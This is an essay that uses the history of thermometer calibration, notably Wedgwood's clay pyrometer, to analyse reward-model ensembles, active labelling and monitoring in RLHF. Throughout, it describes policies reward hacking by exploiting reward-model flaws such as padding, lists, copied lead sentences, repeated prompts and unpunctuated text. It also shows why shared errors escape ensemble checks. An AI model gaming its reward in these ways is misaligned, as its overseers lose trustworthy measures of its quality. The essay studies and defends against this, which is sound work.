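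Some warnings come from outside the ensemble. Hellant's thermometer had never gone below about −40 °F in 23 years of observations, so Blagden thought he should have been suspicious when it read hundreds of degrees colder and well-wrapped people could still stay outdoors for an hour or two. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise measured their reward hacks with simple counts, such as the number of characters in a summary and the share of responses containing a list, and compared these counts with the preference data. Khan and Šiljak found that on the slippery floor, the error between each prediction and what happened next rose to 2.08 times normal while disagreement fell.

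Counts like these can detect only what someone thinks to count, and a large change is not necessarily a fault, since half of all users might prefer lists. But a jump from 8% to 50% means the reward models are now scoring many responses of a kind that was uncommon in their training data. Their agreement about those responses should carry little weight until people have read some of them.

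## Extending the trusted range through overlapping calibration

Once people have judged some of the unfamiliar responses, a developer can add those judgements to the training data and retrain the reward models, which should make their scores reliable over a wider range. Thermometrists widened their range in a comparable way. They found a second instrument that worked where the first one failed, and adjusted it until the two agreed over the range where both worked. Pouillet measured down to mercury's freezing point this way, using a thermocouple he had checked against an air thermometer. The gap at the hot end was much larger, because mercury boils at 675 °F (357 °C) and a potter's kiln gets far hotter.

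### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood used the shrinkage of clay to measure the heat of a kiln. As Embleton of the Royal Society explains, he moulded small pieces of clay to fit the wide end of a tapering gauge. After firing, a piece slid further along its channel, and a scale beside it gave the reading. According to Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)*, the channel narrowed from 0.5 inch to 0.3 inch over 240 degrees, so each degree Wedgwood (°W) meant a loss of 1/600 of the piece's original width. In 1782 Wedgwood reported that silver melted at 28 °W, gold at 32 °W and cast iron at 130 °W.

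Nobody could convert these numbers to Fahrenheit, because the clay scale began at red heat, well above mercury's boiling point. Two years later Wedgwood linked the two scales by measuring the expansion of a silver block, which he slid along a second tapering gauge.

| Condition | Silver gauge | Other instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Spring water | 0 | 50 °F |
| Boiling water | 8 | 212 °F |
| Boiling mercury | 27.5 | 600 °F (the value accepted then) |
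| Oven at a low red heat | 66 | 2.25 °W |
| Hotter oven | 92 | 6.25 °W |

From spring water to boiling water, one division of the silver gauge corresponded to 162/8 = 20.25 °F. From spring water to boiling mercury it was 550/27.5 = 20 °F, and Wedgwood adopted 20 throughout. The two oven readings were 26 divisions apart, or 520 °F, while the clay had moved by 4 °W, so one degree Wedgwood was 130 °F. The lower oven reading came to 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370 °F. Subtracting 2.25 × 130 put 0 °W at 1,077.5 °F, which gives

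T = 1,077.5 + 130 W

By this formula silver, at 28 °W, melts at about 4,717 °F. The modern value is near 1,763 °F.

### How an error in the bridge spreads

Wedgwood measured the link between silver and clay over four of his degrees, then relied on it over more than a hundred. Any error in that link grows with distance from the measured range. If his temperature for the hotter oven was off by 10 °F, the formula would be off by 64 °F at the melting point of silver and 319 °F at that of cast iron.

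His real errors were much bigger. The hotter oven works out at 50 + 92 × 20 = 1,890 °F, which is above silver's true melting point, yet the block was still solid. Silver expands more per degree as it gets hotter, perhaps by 12% or more over this range according to Chaldecott, so a fixed 20 °F per division overstated the higher temperatures. The clay also shrank unevenly and kept shrinking the longer it stayed in the fire.

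Wedgwood's figures of 20.25 and 20 °F per division appeared to confirm each other only because of another error, which was taking mercury's boiling point as 600 °F instead of 675 °F. With the correct value, the second figure would have been 22.7, and he would have had a reason to doubt the silver gauge. But adopting 22.7 would have made his estimate of silver's melting point less accurate, raising it to about 5,350 °F, because the mistake had partly offset his other errors. Correcting one calibration in a chain doesn't always make the final result more accurate.

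In 1810 the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau compared the clay pieces with his own platinum instrument. He set 0 °W at 517 °F and each Wedgwood degree equal to 62.5 °F. The table applies both conversions to Wedgwood's readings and includes the modern values from NYU's lecture notes on Chang.

| | Clay reading | Wedgwood, °F | Guyton, °F | Modern, °F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red heat visible in daylight | 0 °W | 1,077 | 517 | 1,036 |
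| Silver melts | 28 °W | 4,717 | 2,267 | 1,763 |
| Gold melts | 32 °W | 5,237 | 2,517 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron melts | 130 °W | 17,977 | 8,642 | 2,100–2,190 |

Guyton's conversion brings the metals closer to their modern values but puts red heat about 500 °F too low, where Wedgwood had been nearly right. No other pair of constants would have worked either, because by modern values one degree Wedgwood corresponds to about 46 °F between silver and gold but about 2 °F between gold and cast iron.

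Guyton's own figure for silver was 1,893 °F, based on a reading of 22 °W that others had obtained since 1782. The geologist James Hall suspected that the clay had changed. Wedgwood's first supply had nearly run out by the end of 1782, and the replacement, dug from the same place, shrank somewhat differently.

### Why the critics prevailed

Other methods soon gave much lower values for silver's melting point. John Daniell measured the expansion of a platinum bar and got 2,233 °F in 1821 and 1,873 °F in 1830, according to Chaldecott. James Prinsep got 1,830 °F in 1827 with alloys whose melting points he had found using an air thermometer, and Pouillet got 1,832 °F in 1836.

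None of these methods had a better foundation than Wedgwood's. Investigators who used the platinum bar had to assume that it expanded evenly. Those who calculated a hot object's temperature from the amount of ice it melted had to assume that its heat capacity stayed constant, and those who timed its cooling had to assume a law of cooling. The air thermometer had no conclusive defence until Regnault's work in the 1840s, and his tests stopped near 340 °C (about 640 °F), far below the melting point of silver. Chang writes that the rival standards' "main strength was in their agreement with each other."

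That agreement was often rough. For cast iron, the other methods gave values from 1,601 to 3,479 °F. As at the cold end of the scale, agreement between methods could rule out a huge error, such as Wedgwood's 17,977 °F, but not a small one. The three values for silver from 1827 to 1836 lay within 43 °F of each other but were all 67 to 110 °F too high, and two of them depended on air thermometers.

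### Five ways to extend a scale

Chang gives two criteria for extending a measurement into a new range. Conformity requires the new standard to fit what the concept already means there, so a scale that gives lower readings for hotter fires would fail. The overlap criterion requires the old and new standards to give consistent results wherever both apply. NYU's notes list five strategies, and the table's last column adds an analogy for each that is not Chang's.

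| Strategy | Example in thermometry | Weakness | Reward-model analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected scale | Clay degrees before the silver block | No conversion to the old scale | A separate rubric for a new kind of response |
| Intermediate patch | Wedgwood's silver block | Its errors affect everything beyond it | Judges who can assess both old and new responses |
| Single whole-range standard | Alcohol for cold, platinum for heat | Alcohol disagrees with mercury and air, and platinum eventually melts | One strong judge for every response |
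| Extrapolated law, or "leapfrogging" | A metal's expansion, measured at low temperatures | The law may not hold at high ones | An old reward model applied to new responses |
| Theoretical unification | A theory that justifies each instrument | The theory has to be sound | None yet |

A developer who trains a policy against an unchanged reward model is leapfrogging, because the model scores new responses by extending a pattern it learned from old ones. New human labels can act as a patch if people judge the new responses as reliably as they judged the old ones.

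### Relabelling and retraining

The developer samples responses from the improved policy, asks people to compare them, retrains the reward model with the new comparisons, improves the policy again, and repeats. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran this loop continuously on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds for each comparison. The experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Collecting comparisons while the policy trained kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

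Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeating the process helps. They ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human labellers, and the reward models being trained had 70 or 160 million. After one round, scores from the simulated labeller collapsed below zero for policies at a KL divergence of about 200 from their starting point, compared with 3.2 for picking the best of 64 responses. After four rounds, scores stayed positive even at a divergence of about 200.

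Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round produced the largest gains. Training on only the latest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one. Pooling the comparisons resembles keeping the ice and steam points when adding a higher fixed point to a thermometer's calibration. The subranges of ITS-90 similarly keep the triple point of water.

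Improvement slowed after the third round, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth in every design. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable. Policies that had already exploited a reward model were hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

More frequent retraining can reduce the number of labels needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for training nine-billion-parameter Gemma models at Google DeepMind. One collected all its comparisons from the original policy, another retrained from scratch every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both the reward model and the policy every 64. The third did much better than the first. A fourth added a rule for choosing informative pairs, and with fewer than 20,000 comparisons it matched the first schedule's results with 200,000. The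 comparisons again came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves, so it has the weakness of leapfrogging.

### Choosing what people should label

The rule in that fourth version chose pairs by disagreement. The reward model had 100 extra heads, and for each prompt the method drew 16 responses and submitted for labeling the pair on which the heads' predicted preferences varied most. If models already agree about a pair, a label for it will probably change them little. This is also why DivDis needs only a few labels, which it uses on inputs where its heads disagree.

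Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs with the highest variance across an ensemble, but reported that this made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving tested the idea in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), using summaries that people had already compared. Their method repeatedly drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human label for the most informative one, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and neither did two other methods.

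Gleave and Irving then replaced the people with a trained model whose preferences they knew exactly, so they could measure each prediction's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because all had started from one pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that different pretraining seeds produce more disagreement is consistent with this. But Asghari and colleagues' 100 heads also shared one network, and choosing responses by the heads' disagreement still helped, possibly because the responses were newly generated by the current policy. Gleave and Irving had warned that choosing from a fixed pool might hide some of the benefit.

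Uncertainty can also come from the people. If half of all readers prefer each summary, one more label is close to a coin toss, however uncertain the reward model is. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, try to separate this from disagreement between models. Each member of their ensemble votes for its favourite among 20 responses to a prompt, and the method computes the vote entropy

VE = −Σ p_j log p_j

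where p_j is the share of members that vote for response j. If ten members all chose the same response, the entropy would be 0. An even split between two responses would give 0.69, and ten different favourites would give 2.30. In each batch the method sends the high-entropy prompts to a labeller and lets the ensemble label the rest. It drops pairs on which the members are individually unsure, with predicted preferences near 50%.

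With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 18,300 labels, AERO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.39% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge. Its closest rival reached 44.36% with 27,300 labels, and a method without active selection reached 40.47% with 38,400. Each figure comes from a single training run. A control on a one-billion-parameter model is better evidence for using disagreement to choose prompts. Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random, and AERO had a higher average win rate over three runs at every number of labels they compared.

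Other recent results are less encouraging. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choosing the most uncertain pairs raised the average benchmark score of trained policies by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Reward models gained 0.297 on RewardBench 2 with uncertain pairs and 0.278 with random ones, a difference just under the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. Pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked better on both measures, probably because their labels are clearer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that chose prompts on which the policy's own output was most uncertain, then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. The method gave no consistent gain in win rate over random choice, and each update took about 20 times as long. It did not use an ensemble, so the result is only indirect evidence about disagreement between reward models.

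The positive results from 2026 all used simulated labellers, and AERO's always gave the same answer to the same comparison. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced human labels for simulated control tasks, none of the active methods beat its own random version. Gleave and Irving's negative result also came from human labels. Two studies of different tasks don't prove that noise in human labels is the cause, but a developer shouldn't expect AERO's savings until someone reproduces them with human labellers.

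Using disagreement to choose what people label also misses errors that all the models share. If every model in an ensemble overrated lists, AERO would treat their agreement as confidence, and the ensemble would label those prompts itself. A developer can guard against this by also having people label a random sample of responses, including some on which every model agrees.

The labeller can also be a language model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes sending uncertain pairs to a stronger language model and using its answers directly in policy training. The natural next step would be to train the reward model on those answers too, but the stronger model would then be part of the bridge, and its errors would carry over into the reward model, as the errors of Wedgwood's silver carried over into his temperature scale.

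### Extending the range without new labels

When nobody can label the new responses, a model could label the next batch itself, train on those labels, and move on to a slightly more distant batch. This method is called self-training. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves a limit on how far the method's errors can grow when the data change gradually.

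Their main result concerns linear classifiers with two classes and makes four assumptions:

- At every step, some classifier with weights of length at most R has a low loss.
- From one step to the next, no input has to move by more than ρ, where ρ is less than 1/R, the margin the classifier tries to keep between the inputs and its boundary.
- The share of each class stays the same.
- The inputs are not too large on average.

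If the first classifier has loss α₀, which can be at most 1, then after T steps the loss is at most

β^(T+1) × (α₀ + sampling error), where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples per step grows. Because β is at least 2, the bound at least doubles with every step. Suppose the first classifier has a loss of 0.001 and each step covers a fifth of the margin, which makes β 2.5. With unlimited data, the bound is 0.04 after three steps and 0.24 after five, and after seven it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

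Smaller steps lower β, but more of them are needed. Covering a total distance of two margins multiplies the initial loss by up to 1,296 in three steps, 1,024 in four and 1,372 in five. Kumar and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially. With a different analysis, *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) obtained a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps, and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) used this kind of bound to study which intermediate steps are best.

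In experiments, adapting in gradual steps worked better than adapting all at once. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on nearly upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. It scored 31.9% without adaptation, 33.0% after self-training directly on the rotated digits, and 87.9% after self-training through the angles in between. On American school portraits, with training photographs from 1905–35 and test photographs from 1969–73, the classifier scored 75.3% without adaptation, 76.9% after direct self-training, and 83.8% after gradual self-training.

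Each intermediate example has to fall between the two extremes. When the researchers replaced the gradual rotation with a changing mixture of upright and fully rotated digits, accuracy was only 33.5%. By analogy, a developer would need responses from policies partway through training, because a blend of the first and last policies' responses contains no intermediate ones. No source here tests this on reward models.

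Fresh human labels avoid this kind of compounding because each round has a new check from outside the model. Singhal and colleagues train the policy on their ensemble's own labels but never retrain the ensemble on them, because they expect that doing so would gradually corrupt the ensemble.

### Where responses differ from temperatures

Responses do not lie along a single line as temperatures do, so a developer cannot simply extend the trusted range to whatever comes next. Two sets of responses may overlap in length but not in subject. Successive versions of a policy do form a sequence, but it follows only one path through the possible responses. If the developer restarts the policy, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, it may exploit a different error and reach responses that nobody labelled in the previous round.

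Wolf and colleagues compared the distribution of scores from the reward model in training with the distribution from their simulated labeller. In all four rounds, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, which showed the limits of each round's labels.

The patch also fails if people cannot judge the new responses well. Gleave and Irving recount that Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but their model learned simply to copy the opening sentences of each article. This was apparently because labellers short of time preferred copied sentences, which were a quick sign of accuracy. The model would have learned the same preference from more comparisons made under the same time pressure.

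Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as responses grow more complex, and suggest that an AI system could help, for example by writing a rationale for a person to check. This help changes the measuring instrument, and the physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that two sets of measuring operations strictly define two concepts, even if they share a name. A developer can test whether aided and unaided judgements measure the same thing by comparing them on responses that people can still assess alone.

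Two further checks would show whether the human standard is drifting. The developer can include some old comparisons in every new round and see whether people still answer them the same way. Experts can also spend hours checking a sample of the new responses that ordinary labellers judged in minutes. If the experts often overturn the quick judgements on new responses but rarely on old ones, the new responses are outside the range where quick judgements are reliable, and further rounds of labelling will carry the error into later calibrations.

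## Using disagreement while a policy is trained against the scores

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them, so a policy changes in response to the scores, whereas the Siberian weather did not respond to Gmelin's thermometer. A closer parallel would be a furnace worker who is paid according to a thermometer's reading and finds that a candle under the bulb raises the reading. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how superficial signs of quality can come to dominate the score under strong optimisation.

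An error that affects one response in ten thousand matters little when a developer scores ordinary responses, but training a policy against the scores can make that kind of response common. A developer with several reward models can try to prevent this by combining their scores so that one model's error has less effect on the combined score.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose five reward models, with their scores already centred, rate three responses to one prompt. Response A is poor, but one model badly overrates it. Response B is fair. Response C is the best, but one model badly underrates it.

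| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The mean selects A, the median selects C, and the other two rules select B. The mean works well when each model makes many small, unrelated errors, because these largely cancel out, but a fifth of any one model's error always passes into the result. The median is robust to a single wild score in either direction, but it fails once three of the five models share a mistake.

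Taking the minimum score protects against overrating as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, and it has no settings to tune. However, a good response gets a low score if any one model underrates it. Subtracting a multiple of the spread is more gradual, but the developer has to choose the multiple, and the rule penalises a response that one model underrates just as it penalises one that a model overrates.

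These rules are still in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a reward model that outputs a probability distribution instead of a number, and derives the common rules as approximations or limiting cases of one expression. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a reciprocal discount instead of subtraction, so the reward shrinks smoothly as uncertainty grows. This discount requires scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, because shrinking a negative score towards zero raises it.

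The training algorithm can also undo a cautious rule. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, draws several responses to a prompt and converts their scores to z-scores, which discards the size of the gaps between them. When the responses are almost equally good, small scoring errors therefore affect the policy as much as large differences in quality would. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that this step doesn't account for how reliable each score is, so it can push the policy towards the responses whose scores are least certain. One remedy would be to skip any group whose scores differ by less than the reward models usually disagree.

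### Two early tests and why they disagree

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean of an ensemble's scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of seven billion parameters, so that they always had the right answer to compare against. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and in one version of the data they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

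The best-of-n experiments used reward models of 44 million parameters and selected from up to 12,500 responses, a KL divergence of about 8.4. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean score still led to reward hacking, with the gold score falling as n grew, but selecting by the minimum score or with a variance penalty did not.

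In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced its final performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. In their largest experiment on Reddit summaries, with best-of-n selection, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with the mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with the mean of five with different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so all three win rates are probably too high.

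The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on the summaries. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training score was still rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pretraining ensembles only when their members were the smallest size.

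The kind of diversity in the ensembles cannot explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They varied only the fine-tuning seed, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker kind of variation, and this alone should have made their results worse.

The labels are a more likely reason. Random flips do not favour any particular style, whereas people's judgements have consistent biases that every member of an ensemble can learn and exaggerate. The gold model also produced the labels and scored the final responses, so any response it overrated counted as good. A synthetic test cannot reveal an error that the small reward models share with the gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues could find such errors because they read the policies' outputs.

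The teams also trained their policies differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty until it had roughly stopped changing, while Coste and colleagues tracked the score during a run. A policy partway through a run may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses possible at that distance from its starting point. Neither team compared synthetic with human labels directly, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

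A later method, *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, so only one network has to run. An AI judge preferred policies trained against it to a policy trained on one ordinary reward model 79.4% of the time. The score on a separate control model still rose and then collapsed, but the collapse came later with ten averaged models than with two. Weight averaging works only if the models share their pretraining, so it can't use models that were pretrained differently, which is the more useful kind of diversity. The developer also can't measure disagreement without keeping the separate models.

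### How shared errors escape notice

Every rule above uses differences between the models' scores, so none of them can correct an error that raises all the scores equally. A simple calculation shows how much damage such an error can do. Let model j give a response the score

s_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error shared by all the models, and u_j is an error of that model alone. Suppose q, c and the five u_j are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide errors in the same way.

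The developer draws 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, R = q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the five separate errors. The variance of R is 1 + 1 + 1/5 = 2.2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning R averages 2.51 × √2.2 = 3.72. In a sum of independent normal variables with mean zero, each variable's expected share of the total is proportional to its variance. The winner's expected quality is therefore 3.72 / 2.2 = 1.69. Its expected shared error is also 1.69, and its separate errors contribute an average of 0.34.

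The developer cannot detect this from the spread among the five scores. q and c cancel when one score is subtracted from another, so the spread depends only on how the u_j differ from their own average. For normal variables with equal variances, those differences are independent of the average, and therefore of R. Selecting a response for its high R therefore does not affect the spread, which has an expected variance of 1 for the winning response, as for any other.

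Adding models helps very little:

| Models averaged | Expected quality | Expected shared error | Expected separate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 5, with no shared error | 2.29 | 0 | 0.46 |

Going from five reward models to an unlimited number raises expected quality by 0.08, while removing the shared error from five models raises it by 0.60. Cautious rules do slightly worse than the mean. For example, selecting by the minimum score gives an expected quality of only about 1.6, because the minimum of five separate errors has a variance of about 0.45, compared with 0.2 for their average. In this setup, no rule that uses the five scores can beat the mean.

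Reinforcement learning divides the gain in the same way. The policy that maximises average score minus λ times the KL divergence multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/λ). In the normal model, this raises expected quality and the shared error by 1/λ each (2 at λ = 0.5) and leaves the spread unchanged.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general result that does not assume normal errors. As an ensemble grows, the best policy for its average score performs increasingly like the best policy for the average reward model that the training procedure would produce. Averaging over more models therefore removes the errors peculiar to each one but not any bias in the procedure. They also show that the harm from errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. An error of one point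 multiplies a response's relative probability by e² ≈ 7 when the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.5 and by e⁴ ≈ 55 when λ is 0.25.

No statistic computed from the scores can recover the shared error either. In the example, q and c have the same distribution, so the five scores would look the same if c were the quality and q the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, any quantity that varies between responses can be counted as shared error instead of quality without changing any score. Separating the two therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

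### What changes under other assumptions

The shared error could vary more than quality does. If its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 has an expected quality of 1.10 and an expected shared error of 4.40, and the spread is still no larger than usual.

In the normal model, quality always rises with more selection, but more slowly than the score. The best of 1,000 has an expected quality of 2.19. But in real reward hacking, quality eventually falls, as when a policy pads its answers until they become worse. A fall in quality requires something the normal model leaves out, such as a shared error that tends to be high where quality is low, or one that is occasionally enormous.

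Another assumption is that the separate errors are equally large for every response. Disagreement becomes useful when their size varies between responses. Suppose 10 of the 100 responses are unfamiliar, and each model's separate error on them has a standard deviation of 4. One of those 10 then has the highest average score about 44% of the time, so the chosen response will show unusual disagreement far more often than a response picked at random.

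The assumption that half the error variance is shared can be compared with measurements, though these come mostly from language models prompted to act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, marked each judge's verdicts as right or wrong and correlated the mistakes. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A standard formula converts the correlation ρ into the number of independent judges that would give an equally stable average:

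n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten small judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three large judges to about 1.4. The five reward models in the calculation above, with ρ = 0.5, are equivalent to 1.7. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

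So a correlation of 0.5 is towards the high end, but not extreme. Lowering the correlation to 0.21 while keeping the total error the same gives an expected quality of 1.90 and a shared error of 0.80. But 0.21 may be too low to use here, because correlations calculated from whether verdicts are right or wrong tend to be lower than those between the underlying score errors.

### Searching for responses that divide the models

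If unfamiliar responses sometimes divide the reward models, a developer can look for such responses before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a method called Adv-RM, developed by researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. It trains a separate policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second model scores very low:

maximise r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), provided r₁(x, y) exceeds the average score of ordinary responses

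Here λ is greater than 1, so lowering the second model's score counts for more than raising the target's. The researchers keep only responses where the gap between the two scores is far larger than usual. They pair about 1,000 of these with ordinary responses, label the ordinary ones as better, and retrain the target on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds.

The attacks worked on strong models. Human judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100% of tested pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Each model had a different, crude weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron to text without punctuation. Attacks on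 one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so a second model could expose them.

In the same experiments, disagreement was much more informative on adversarial responses than on ordinary ones. Its correlation with quality, as measured by a gold model, was −0.70 on adversarial responses and only −0.05 on ordinary ones. The target model's scores for the adversarial responses were uniformly high, so large disagreement mostly meant that the second model had given a low score, which was usually correct. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement therefore mostly adds noise for ordinary responses, and a threshold that acts only on extreme disagreement fits these results better.

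Policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with retrained reward models as with ordinary ones, and training was more stable than with an ensemble's mean score or the mean minus the standard deviation. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed most of the benefit. The procedure took about three times as much computing, and adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse. It also fails on shared errors, because the search can't find a bad response that both models score highly.

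### Starting from a cautious policy

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy which begins closer to familiar behaviour exploits the reward models more, contrary to what a developer might hope. They trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. They varied β, which controls how strongly this method holds the policy to its starting point. They then trained each version further against the average of three small reward models, while checking its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

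| β | Hacking damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

"Damage" is the amount by which the rescaled training score exceeded the rescaled accuracy, summed over the run. Disagreement rose with β even though the more cautious policies' responses were closer to the reward models' training data. If that result holds up, reward models can disagree even on responses close to their training data.

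The evidence for the main claim is weak. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation cannot be significant at the reported 5% level. The same β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of cautious initial training.

The damage measure is fragile too. It divides each score by its starting value, and the gap for the lowest β reached −3 million, which suggests a starting value near zero. The measure counts only positive gaps as damage, but the gap was negative for most of the run.

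The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the policy's output less varied. But the measured variety was almost identical in all three policies, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that variety should increase with β. The result is a reason to keep monitoring a policy after a cautious start, but not to choose a low β.

### What to monitor

The most useful measurement is a judgement that did not contribute to the training score. People can regularly compare the current policy's responses with those of a fixed earlier version, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a change of less than about five points could easily be due to chance. The sample should include responses on which all the reward models agree.

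A reward model held out of training is cheaper but much less informative. In the calculation above, the winning response's average score overstated its quality by 2.03. A sixth model with the same shared error would score that response 3.38 on average, against 3.72 from the five used for selection. The 0.34 difference is only about a sixth of the overstatement. A gap between the training score and the held-out score is a reason to worry, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the training score is accurate.

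A judge with different weaknesses helps more. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of large judges were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40). The correlation between a large judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six large ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the best three large judges alone (93.3%), so the small judges are more useful for finding errors than for voting.

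Afrin and Shihab show that an imperfect reference judge's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble, because they shift every model's apparent error by the same amount. With two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an answer checker and a human reader, the developer can subtract each reference's score from the ensemble's and calculate the covariance of the two results. This covariance estimates the variance of the ensemble's error, because the references' errors don't contribute to it on average. But with 80 pairs of responses, their guaranteed bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would need about 100,000 pairs.

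Disagreement is still worth recording, and when it rises a person should read the extreme cases. The developer should also track the KL divergence, how varied the responses are, and simple counts such as length.

### When to stop

The developer can't use the training score to decide when to stop, because it can keep rising long after quality has begun to fall, as it did in *Rubric Dropout*'s medical example. A workable rule is to save the policy at each check, keep the version that does best in outside evaluation, and stop when two checks in a row fail to improve on it. The best of many noisy results is probably partly luck, so the developer should confirm the chosen version with new comparisons.

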